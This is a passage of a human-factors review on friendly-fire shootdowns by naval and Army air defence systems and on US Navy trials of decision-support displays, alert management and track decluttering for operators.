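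Fogarty recommended redesigning the large screens so they could show altitude, and making the transponder panel follow the hooked track. Crowe wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also began a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

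### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot can run an engagement in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise the shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. This mode suits ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. The Patriot operates in more crowded and ambiguous airspace.

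The system's first failure was to misclassify a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and its crew accepted the classification. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

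Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as it had a launcher ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F-18. Hawley believes the crew did not know for certain at launch that they were engaging an aircraft.

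The director was wrong about what the system would do next, which is a failure of projection. A more accurate list of tracks would have removed the false missile but would not have shown him what his order would trigger. He needed a message about the system's own state, such as "automatic mode: will fire when a launcher is ready".

The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. In another incident, a US fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that had mistakenly tracked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* places all three in March and April 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined them and found three shortfalls:

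- The military transponder system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Batteries had weak links to other radars and to one another, so a crew could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

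Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1. The around 60 batteries in the field could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistaken engagements. The same base-rate problem makes most alerts false when few tracks are hostile.

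The automation did what engineers had designed it to do. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who trust automation too little, but he criticises the Army for teaching crews to trust it everywhere.

Hawley traces this to the Gulf War of 1991, after which pride in the Patriot's performance turned into complacency. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Much of that training was rote drills that operators passed by completing the procedure, and few exercises included a doubtful track that they had to question. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even when an operator has the power to stop it.

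Major General Michael Vane, then the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Vane also worried that crews were not taking in what their displays showed. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant for that long. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments on long watches. Hawley has a stake in the argument, since he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, but the board independently found, as he did, that crews had been trained to trust the system.

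After 2003, the Army taught operators to query the system about how it had classified a track, so they could ask for something like an explanation. Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, so the tests don't show how much these queries could help an experienced crew.

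### USS Gettysburg and two Navy jets

Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired one missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later, and Air Force Times describes it in detail.

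The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours before. Houthi forces answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors to object. The air defence plan for the night had not reached every unit. The cruiser had rejoined the group only three days earlier and had operated with it on seven of the previous 45 days.

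The cruiser's picture of the air was also incomplete. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagement, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble.

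The most serious fault was in the ship's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder equipment. It had failed intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing out-of-date replies or failing to match a reply to its track. The operators on duty did not know it wasn't working. They also thought every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

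The meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on whether the equipment is working. In a hypothetical example, a ship is tracking 18 friendly aircraft and two missiles, and working IFF marks 17 of the aircraft as friendly. Two of the three unmarked tracks are missiles. If IFF fails completely, all 20 tracks are unmarked and only one in ten is a missile, but an operator who does not know about the failure will still treat an unmarked track as probably hostile. A display should therefore report the condition of its sources as well as the data they provide.

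The crew were slow to recognise the mistake even after firing. Around the time of the launches, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators found that a third F/A-18 had also been a target, although nobody fired at it.

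The investigation concluded that the commanding officer had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. It found his decision wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier events, some outside his control, had limited his choices. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning nobody challenged the error firmly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that crew members relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems.

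The Navy treated the case as an equipment problem as well as a training problem. It found the same IFF fault on other ships and told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting defects in the Aegis combat system. Better training might have led somebody to question the air picture, but a clear warning that IFF had failed would have given them a specific reason to do so.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

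Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). A day later, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Neither government appears to have published a finding since. Without an account of what the shooter saw, the case supports no conclusion about air defence displays.

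### Messages, silence and trust

The three investigated cases combine failures that call for different remedies. Reducing the number of messages helps an operator who has too many, but it does not supply a vital fact that is missing, which requires an additional message.

| Failure | Vincennes | Patriot | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many messages | Crowded voice circuits during a gun battle | Not a published finding | Distractions on watch, but no clear finding of overload |
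| Wrong messages | Another aircraft's transponder reply; spoken reports of a descent | A jet classified as a missile; a missile track caused by interference | Friendly jets classed as unknown, then as missiles |
| Missing messages | No altitude on the large screens | No reliable sign that aircraft were friendly; little data from other radars | No warning to the watch that IFF had failed |
| Misplaced trust | In colleagues' reports, over the console data | In the computer's classification | In IFF and Link 16 |

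Only the Vincennes findings clearly describe too many messages, and most of those were spoken. Showing fewer alerts on a screen would not have reduced the voice traffic, and it would not have addressed the false missile track in 2003 or the failed IFF in 2024.

The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the altitude on their consoles, while the Patriot crews needed to doubt their computer. Training operators to trust displays more, or less, would therefore help in one case and do harm in the other. Operators need to know which information is reliable at that moment. An AI decision aid could include this with its recommendations, for example by showing that an identification rests on one transponder reply or that IFF is down. However, displaying a message does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The Vincennes air defence adviser did not look at the correct altitude, even though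 it was directly in front of him.

The cases provide less evidence about fatigue. Crist attributed the false reports on Vincennes that the aircraft was descending to fatigue, stress and tension, but the crew had been at battle stations for only about 41 minutes when they fired. Gettysburg's crew had been through hours of operations and an attack, and they described the added stress. The Navy's published summary does not list fatigue among the causes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials acknowledged the pressure of the nine-month deployment but considered its four major incidents, including this shootdown, preventable. No investigation measured how the crew's awareness changed from hour to hour.

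### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators study crews who fired at the wrong aircraft, but they rarely look as closely at crews who were equally confused and held their fire, or whose misunderstanding of the situation did no harm. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a crowded voice circuit or missing altitude data makes a shootdown more likely or is just common in combat.

The closest comparison is with the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from Vincennes. Its captain also saw the airliner, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. Two of his crew had thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. But the aircraft was not heading straight for Sides, and Sides was not fighting gunboats. Its crew's better judgement could have come from their displays, their calmer room or the aircraft's path, and comparing only two ships can't show which.

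Knowing the outcome also changes what people remember and how others judge them. One Vincennes supervisor recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles. The data tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. Investigators could not check some important points because the system kept no recoverable record of console actions at the positions of the captain and his air defence adviser. In the Patriot case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the evidence looked much clearer once the board knew the target was an F-18.

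The same facts can also support different explanations. *Patriot Wars* emphasises training and trust, whereas *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and Patriot cases to how the military buys and develops software. The explanations are compatible, but each suggests fixing a different problem first, and the accident record cannot show which fix would have prevented more deaths.

None of these systems was a modern AI aid that explained its advice. Crowe pointed out that no one had claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and on Vincennes a person supplied the identity "F-14". The investigations therefore can't show whether a crew who believed they were under attack would have read an explanation such as "one military reply, not linked to this track", or whether reading it would have changed their minds.

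## Trials with naval officers: alerts, responses and evidence on one display

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers put alerts, recommendations and explanations together on one display and tested it on experienced officers in a simulator. They also had in mind the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, whose captain had decided that an approaching Iraqi jet was no threat before it hit his ship with two missiles. A display that only made crews slower to fire might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped Stark; crews needed to tell dangerous aircraft from harmless ones sooner.

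### How commanders assess a track

The programme began by studying how officers already made these decisions. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 183 decisions by commanders on Aegis cruisers in 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was going on. In about 87 per cent of the judgements, officers used feature matching, comparing the track with cases they knew. For example, an aircraft climbing along an air lane at an airliner's speed looks like the airliners an officer has seen before. In 12 or 13 per cent (the programme's papers differ slightly), officers built a story to explain facts that fitted no familiar case, such as that a silent aircraft off the air lane was an airliner with a failed radio, flying around a storm.

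The other 80 decisions were about what to do. Officers recognised a suitable tactic in about 95 per cent of them and compared several options in the other 5 per cent. Twenty of the 80 decisions were meant to end the incident, 24 to put the ship in a better position, 22 to manage its resources and 14 to gain information. A list that offered only "fire" and "hold fire" would have left out most of these decisions.

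These percentages describe how officers decided, not how often they were right. In baseline tests with simulated versions of their existing displays, six pairs of officers worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 important tracks. They took only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required and made an average of 14 serious errors. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists typical mistakes. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed an action they had taken to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout the scenario, whatever new information arrived.

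The designers therefore wanted graphs that an officer could match to a familiar case at a glance, and a list of evidence for cases where the officer had to piece together an explanation.

### The modules

The display sat beside the officers' usual map and consoles. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the version the Navy tested.

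| Module | What it showed | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Range, speed, altitude and other figures for one track, and whether the aid rated it a threat | Data and a recommendation |
| Track profile | A graph of the track's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Data |
| Response manager | A timeline of pre-planned actions for one track | Recommendation |
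| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Explanation |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing which of eight values fitted a typical threat | Explanation |
| Track priority list | The most important tracks in order, with the next action due on each | Recommendation |
| Alerts list | The latest alert on each track and its time, with earlier alerts a click away | Alert |

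The track profile drew an aircraft's whole path and replayed it whenever an officer selected the track, so officers no longer had to remember earlier altitudes to tell whether the aircraft was descending.

The response manager showed each action as a bar on a scale marked in miles, running from the longest to the shortest range at which the action would be effective. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours separated completed actions from outstanding ones. For an unidentified aircraft 50 miles away, the pointer might be inside the bar for a first radio query, with the bars for a stronger warning and for illuminating the aircraft with radar still ahead. The officer could see which actions were due now and which came next, which supports projection.

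To use the basis for assessment module, the officer chose a hypothesis: threat, non-threat or unknown. The module then listed the supporting evidence, the evidence against and the assumptions that the officer would have to accept. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and an officer who noticed this could send a friendly aircraft to look. The module also showed which data were missing. The designers hoped that it would stop officers from keeping an early guess just because they never saw the evidence against it.

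All of this advice came from fixed rules. Preset criteria triggered the alerts, and the pre-planned responses came from a ship's standing orders. Morrison and colleagues deliberately left as much of the decision-making as possible to the officers, and the aid did not filter out data. Officers who had seen earlier versions had asked for access to the raw data before any decision to fire. Hutchins and colleagues called the modules "status" displays, which show what is happening and why, rather than "command" displays, which show only what to do. They acknowledged that the response manager did both. The priority list also recommended which track to deal with first.

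### The trial with eight teams

Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, took part in the main trial. Each team completed two scenarios with the aid beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and gave the teams training and two practice runs first. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping near a coast, where a very large number of tracks, many of them ambiguous, appeared in a short time.

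At set times, the researchers asked each team to name the tracks of greatest tactical interest, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. They did not use SAGAT. With the aid, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle probes. At the late probe, they did about equally well with and without it. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the critical tracks had become obvious by then. Even a temporary advantage could be valuable, because a crew that recognises a dangerous track early has more ways to respond.

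However, the aid displayed a ranked list of important tracks, and the researchers do not report blanking it during the probes, so an officer could have read the answer from the list. The result shows that teams with the aid could identify the right tracks sooner, but not that they understood why those tracks mattered. Asking whether a named aircraft was climbing, or what would make it harmless, would have tested their understanding more directly.

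Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They warned or illuminated about the same number of tracks as they did without it. The researchers had expected better-informed commanders to delay these more provocative steps, and several experts argued that a commander who understood the situation well might rightly hold back. Because that is possible, the number of warnings is weak evidence of either good or poor awareness.

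What the teams said to one another gives more specific evidence. They exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the aid. About 20 per cent of all communications served to clarify something, and the subjects of these clarifications changed in line with what the aid displayed:

- Teams had less need to clarify speed, altitude, radar emissions and the identity of tracks, all of which the aid showed.
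- They asked just as often where a track was on the map, which the aid did not show because it had no link to the map.
- They asked just as often how an aircraft had responded to a warning, which the aid did not show either.

This pattern suggests that officers took information from the display instead of asking for it, since a general boost in confidence or effort would not easily explain it. In one case, a commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track's history and saw the reason without asking. Fewer questions leave more room for reports on a crowded voice circuit like the one on Vincennes.

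The teams talked less about data when they had the aid, but the share of their communication spent on assessing what aircraft intended was about the same as without it. They may have thought more without saying so.

The drop in spoken sensor data was barely statistically significant, and the calculation seems to treat the eight teams as 16 separate comparisons, which makes a chance difference easier to mistake for a real one. Morrison and colleagues also conclude that the aid lowered workload, but they report no workload scores from the trial.

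### Which modules the officers used

Observers checked once a minute whether each officer was attending to the aid, and found that they were in 66 per cent of checks. Commanding officers and tactical action officers both mostly used the top half of the screen, which held the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. Commanding officers used the aid somewhat more, particularly to follow a track's behaviour and see which responses were still outstanding.

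Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, recorded the eye movements of seven officers using the same display. The officers looked at it about 5.5 times a minute and, on average, for no more than 30 per cent of the time, so the 66 per cent is not the share of time they spent looking at the aid. In the busier scenario their looks became longer, and the differences between officers grew. The data were preliminary, but they suggest that officers used the display in short glances between other work, so a module that takes several seconds to read would fit poorly into their routine.

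The ratings support this. The officers rated the aid overall at 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. They found the modules that were mostly text harder to use than the graphs, and the alerts list was among the worst. Alerts are meant to save the operator from searching, but an officer who read one in the list still had to match its track number to an aircraft on a separate map.

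The officers said that the basis for assessment module helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. They gave these opinions after the session, and the trial's reported results do not show whether the module prevented any such attack.

A small part of the eye-tracking study shows when an officer might turn to the evidence. The researchers showed one tactical action officer still images of the display and asked six kinds of question, five times each. When they asked what priority he would give a track, he looked at the threat assessment module in one trial out of five. When they asked why his assessment might be wrong, he looked at it in all five, but he also searched almost everything else on the screen, including the alerts. Experts had expected him to consult the alerts in 39 per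 cent of these trials, but he did so in 80 per cent. With just one officer and no time pressure, the result only hints that officers may need a reason to doubt themselves before they open an explanation, and that a list of evidence in one module may not be enough to test that doubt.

### Moving the alerts to the tracks

For the second version, the designers replaced the separate alerts list with a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen. Each button showed the main details of one track. The highest-priority track was on the left, and the buttons moved as priorities changed. Each button contained a smaller alert button, which was cyan if a new alert had arrived since the officer last opened the track and grey otherwise. Holding down the alert button opened a list of that track's alerts.

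The list showed how long ago each alert occurred instead of the clock time. "Four minutes ago" is easier to use than "06:50" because the officer does not have to check a clock and subtract. The designers also added a map to the display, increased the number of tracks in the priority list from 10 to 18 and added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They removed the comparison to norms, which officers had disliked and had not used as intended.

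The buttons reduce the work of matching an alert to its track, and they let an officer deal with several alerts about one aircraft together. In the workload model of de Greef and Arciszewski, fewer switches between tracks should mean less work. But the buttons also tie recommendations and alerts more closely together, because a button's position shows the priority the aid recommends and its colour signals an alert. The colour shows that something is new, but not how serious it is. A small change of course and a sudden dive towards the ship would both turn the button cyan, and the two alerts would look the same unless a change in priority also moved the button.

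The researchers were still testing this version when they published the results of the first, so those results cannot show that the buttons worked better than the list. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

### How a list of responses changes the orders officers give

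Defensive actions may have improved because the aid helped officers to recognise threats earlier, or simply because the response manager reminded them what to do. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool* (St. John, 1998) tested the response list separately.

Sixteen US Navy officers looked at eight printed snapshots of air situations for up to 15 seconds each. Every snapshot had a map, details of one aircraft and a list of possible responses. Five of the aircraft were assumed to be commercial and three to be hostile, and all were behaving somewhat provocatively. The officers gave an order and rated the threat from 1 to 7. They then repeated the exercise with the same snapshots and a different version of the list, until they had used three versions:

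- **Generic.** The list showed every response, from monitoring to engagement, whatever the aircraft.
- **Track-specific.** The list showed only the responses suited to the assumed type of aircraft. For commercial aircraft, it contained just the first five, all defensive.
- **Combination.** The list showed every response, with colours and a label to mark those that suited the aircraft.

St. John told the officers that the responses were only suggestions and that they could order anything, or nothing. Even so, they gave less assertive orders towards assumed commercial aircraft when they saw the short, track-specific list. The short list did not change how threatening they rated the aircraft, but it changed their orders because it left out some options.

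The list influenced the eight officers who had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers as strongly as the eight who had not, and a serving tactical action officer on a modern destroyer showed a strong effect. Some participants ran a finger down the list, deciding on each response in turn. St. John concluded that the list worked mainly as a memory aid, with people considering the options in front of them and tending not to think of others.

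Officers gave similar orders with the combination list and the generic list, although the combination list recommended the same responses as the track-specific one. Hiding the other options influenced officers more than marking the preferred ones did. Of the ten officers St. John asked, seven preferred the combination list, three the generic list and none the track-specific list. Those who chose the generic list did not want the aid to classify an aircraft too early.

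The size of the effect partly reflects the scoring. St. John scored orders from 0 to 5 by how aggressive they were, and an officer who chose any of the five responses on the short commercial list scored 0. For assumed enemy aircraft, where the track-specific list kept most of the stronger responses, the version made no significant difference. An earlier experiment by St. John and a colleague, however, had found an effect for both types of aircraft.

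The steady threat ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. All the officers remembered the snapshots from one version to the next, so some may have repeated their earlier ratings to be consistent. None disagreed with how the snapshots classified the aircraft, so the experiment did not test what happens when the aid is wrong. The results also don't show which orders were better, since a restrained response is right for an airliner but could be disastrous if the aircraft is an attacker that looks like one.

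Even with these limits, the experiment weakens the case for treating timely actions as a sign of awareness. A response list can change what officers do without changing what they believe about the aircraft. The teams in the main trial may have defended their ships sooner because they understood the situation better, because the timeline reminded them to act, or both.

### What the trials leave open

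The main trial compared the whole aid with no aid, and Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to measure each module's contribution. The benefit could have come entirely from the altitude graph and the clearer layout, with the alerts adding nothing or even hindering the officers. Officers can therefore use a display with all three kinds of message, but the trial does not show that they need all three.

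The eye-tracking paper argues that removing modules one at a time would be a poor test because the modules share data, so taking one away changes how people use the rest, and because experts are good at working around gaps. These are real difficulties, but a trial could instead switch whole types of message on and off. Alerts, recommendations and explanations could each be present or absent, giving eight possible displays. If the main trial's 32 runs were divided equally among them, each display would get only four runs, but each type of message would be present in 16 runs and absent in 16. That would be enough for a first estimate of what each type contributes, though not of how the types interact.

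The trials were also short. The baseline scenarios lasted about 25 minutes, and Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned 30-minute scenarios for the programme's final experiment. They planned to compare teams on ordinary displays with teams that had both the aid and extra training. Five other teams had used the aid without the training, which could help to separate the effects of the aid from those of the training, but not the effects of the individual modules. Every scenario was busy, and the officers knew that something was about to happen. By the fifth hour of an engagement, officers might ignore an aid that had helped them for the first half hour, or might have stopped checking its output.

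### What carries over to an AI aid

Some findings are about how people read a display, so they should apply whatever software is behind it. A graph of an aircraft's altitude is quicker to use than a number that the operator must remember. The complaint about the alerts list is a reason to attach alerts to tracks, though the trials did not prove that this would solve the problem. If a system recommends one response, St. John's results suggest that it is better to mark it on the full list than to remove the alternatives.

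The findings about trust transfer less well to AI aids. Officers could check the TADMUS recommendations against standing orders they already knew. An AI aid that generates its own advice might propose an action that appears in no order, or rank a track highly for reasons its designers did not foresee. The basis for assessment listed the data the aid had used to work out its threat rating. An AI system that writes an explanation after reaching a verdict may list reasons that did not affect the verdict, and the list would look equally convincing either way. The officers' high ratings for the evidence module do not apply to explanations of that kind.

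Some of the same researchers later considered software that itself evaluates courses of action. In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga used the example of choosing which aircraft should intercept an intruder. The software would compare the candidates and their routes, and the operator would choose. Their design shows several options with their scores on each factor, marks the best option and points out problems with the others. It also indicates missing or unreliable data, conditions the software was not designed for, and factors the calculation leaves out, such as a pilot's experience.

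An operator can glance at the preferred option and any warnings, then open the scores and the data behind them if there is time. This fits how officers used the TADMUS display, which they looked at briefly and occasionally searched for evidence. It also suits the limited time available, since the operator need not read a full explanation with every recommendation.

St. John and colleagues based the design on interviews with four experts, and their paper reports no test of whether it improves operators' decisions. They recognised that tired or overloaded people may reasonably rely on imperfect software because it could still outperform them, but they could not say whether or how a display should account for the operator's fatigue. Designers can include warnings only about the gaps they know of, so a new type of drone or an unfamiliar tactic may cause an error that no warning covers.

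## Trials with naval operators: fewer alerts, dimmed tracks and changing automation

The TADMUS display added graphs, lists and evidence beside the consoles officers already had. Three later projects tried instead to reduce what an operator has to deal with. Engineers working on the US Navy's Aegis combat system cut interruptions from alerts. Researchers in San Diego dimmed the tracks of aircraft that seemed least dangerous, and a Dutch group let software take over some tracks when the crew fell behind. All three groups tested their designs on trained naval personnel.

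### Four ways to interrupt an operator

HAIL (Human Alerting and Interruption Logistics) is an alert manager that Lockheed Martin developed for Aegis with several partners, including the Naval Research Laboratory. According to the laboratory, the Gulf War showed that alert overload was one of the most serious operational problems with Aegis.

McFarlane and Berger's *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology* (2004) uses the example of the identification supervisor, who keeps the identities of hundreds of tracks correct. The 1996 rate of one alert every 11.5 seconds was for this position. By 2004, alerts were less frequent but created more work in total.

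The existing console listed alerts in order of arrival and had a single button for processing them. Operators had to open each alert to read the full message and see which track it concerned. Errors could also put meaningless alerts into the queue, where they buried important ones.

Daniel McFarlane had studied interruptions at the Naval Research Laboratory before he joined Lockheed Martin. His research distinguishes four ways to time them:

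| Method | How it works | Example at an air defence console |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The message interrupts at once | A warning covers the map until the operator responds |
| Negotiated | The operator learns of the message and decides when and how to deal with it | A new line appears in a list, and the operator opens it later |
| Mediated | A third party, human or software, decides when to interrupt | Software holds a routine alert until the operator has finished identifying a track |
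| Scheduled | Messages come at times agreed in advance | Routine alerts appear together every five minutes |

In McFarlane's experiments, people generally performed best with negotiated interruptions, so he designed HAIL around negotiation. But immediate interruption worked better when small differences in timing were critical. They are critical when a ship detects a missile seconds before impact, so an air defence console can't leave every alert to negotiation.

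In *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems*, Obermayer and Nugent had suggested a way to combine the methods for a future Navy console. Their design had five levels of alert, from an icon that the operator can look at whenever convenient to a window that blocks all other work until the operator responds. Operators could postpone less urgent messages, but the software would raise a message's urgency if they postponed it for too long. They had not tested these designs extensively.

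### How HAIL changed the alert queue

HAIL shows the whole queue, so the operator can pick out an important alert without opening the others first. Pointing at an alert highlights its track on the map, which addresses the officers' complaint about the TADMUS alerts list. Five buttons replace the single one. When the operator marks an alert as completed, the display returns to its earlier settings, such as the map range.

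HAIL also separates alerts that require action from those that only give information, and it sends information about equipment to a separate status board. It uses both mediation and negotiation, because the software decides which alerts go to the board and the operator decides what to do with the rest. James Ballas of the Naval Research Laboratory compared HAIL to a secretary who knows when to interrupt a manager, which seems to fit mediation better than negotiation.

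The order in which an operator handles alerts affects how long a critical one waits, even in a short burst. Suppose 15 alerts arrive one second apart, each takes 6 seconds to handle, and only the last is critical. An operator who takes them in order starts on it 70 seconds after it arrives, by which time an aircraft flying at 360 knots has covered seven nautical miles. An operator who notices it in the list can open it after finishing the current alert, within 6 seconds, though the total work is the same.

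Moving messages to the status board reduces the work in the queue. If 30 per cent of the alerts went there, the average interval between alerts in the queue would grow from 11.5 to 16.4 seconds. In the earlier queue model, the mean wait for messages that take 10 seconds each would fall from 67 seconds to about 16. Operators would still need some time to read the board.

### The HAIL trial

McFarlane and Berger tested HAIL on 22 operators with between 3 and 28 years of experience. Most were serving at Aegis training centres, and five were former Navy personnel working as contractors. Technical problems spoiled the data from two people, leaving 20.

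Each operator worked through one scenario with HAIL and a similar one with the existing alert system. The researchers balanced which system came first and which scenario was paired with each system. Both scenarios lasted 35 minutes and showed 240 to 260 tracks over the Arabian Gulf. Each began with a five-minute warm-up, followed by 15 minutes of low stress and 15 of high stress, including a surge of 10 to 15 seconds in which an alert arrived every second. About 70 per cent of the alerts required action.

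The operators used a realistic copy of the Aegis console because the real equipment could not repeat scenarios exactly or record every action. During the surge, they opened alerts sooner on average with HAIL, but McFarlane and Berger do not report how much sooner or give the results of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire that the operators filled in.

The operators said their overall situation awareness was better with HAIL, but the difference in their SAGAT scores between the two systems was not statistically significant.

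This does not prove that awareness was the same. McFarlane and Berger do not give the scores, so the averages may have been almost identical or differed by an amount the trial was too small to confirm. A trial that tests 20 people twice has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about two-thirds of a standard deviation in people's scores, so this one could have missed a smaller gain or loss from HAIL.

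The operators' more detailed ratings suggest another explanation. They compared the systems on 25 points, and HAIL's biggest advantage was in recognising important alerts. By size of advantage, awareness of the alerts came fourth, overall awareness ninth, identifying tracks 18th and awareness of matters outside the alerts 22nd. SAGAT questions normally cover the whole situation. If HAIL mainly helped operators to know what was in the queue, questions about aircraft would show little benefit, even if the operators were right that they had a better grasp of their alerts.

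The operators may also simply have liked the new system. They knew which system was new, and the company developing it ran the trial. Control over interruptions could also have made them more confident, which tends to raise self-ratings.

The SAGAT result does not clearly support the argument that operators will use any time they save to study the wider picture. Operators with HAIL had fewer interruptions and could return more easily to what they had been doing, but the trial detected no improvement in what they knew. They may have saved too little time to make a difference, or used it on the alerts. The researchers also wanted to know whether HAIL did any harm, and moving the equipment messages out of the queue caused no detectable loss of awareness.

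The Naval Research Laboratory later announced that the Navy had adopted HAIL for Aegis. It claimed that HAIL increased operators' ability to perform effectively under frequent interruptions by 25 to 85 per cent, but named no measure or study. It is therefore unclear whether the gain was in the speed of opening alerts, in correct identifications or in something else. The SAGAT scores do not support reading it as a gain in situation awareness.

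### Dimming low-threat aircraft

HAIL does not change the map, but a crowded map can also hide important information. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Manes and colleagues (2004) tried an algorithm that continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those with low ratings. The dimmed symbols stayed on the map, so an operator could still look at them.

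Dimming works as a recommendation about where to look, and a symbol that brightens when an aircraft's rating rises also works as an alert. Neither adds text, which makes dimming attractive during a surge, when operators have little time to read. However, a faint symbol doesn't explain why the software rated the aircraft as harmless.

A rule-based algorithm by Liebhaber and Feher illustrates how such a rating can work. Bela Feher also took part in the dimming study. Navy personnel had found the threat ranking in the TADMUS display too simple, so the new algorithm followed the way experienced operators assess aircraft:

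1. It starts from a template for a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, with a baseline threat rating and the values to expect for each cue.
2. It compares the six most important cues with the template.
3. It raises or lowers the rating according to each value. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8.
4. If any of the six values is unexpected, it goes on to the less important cues. Otherwise it stops.

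The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air defence personnel, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the human ratings. The reported significance level implies that the comparison used only about ten data points. The experts disagreed with one another, and the algorithm's ratings fell within the range of theirs.

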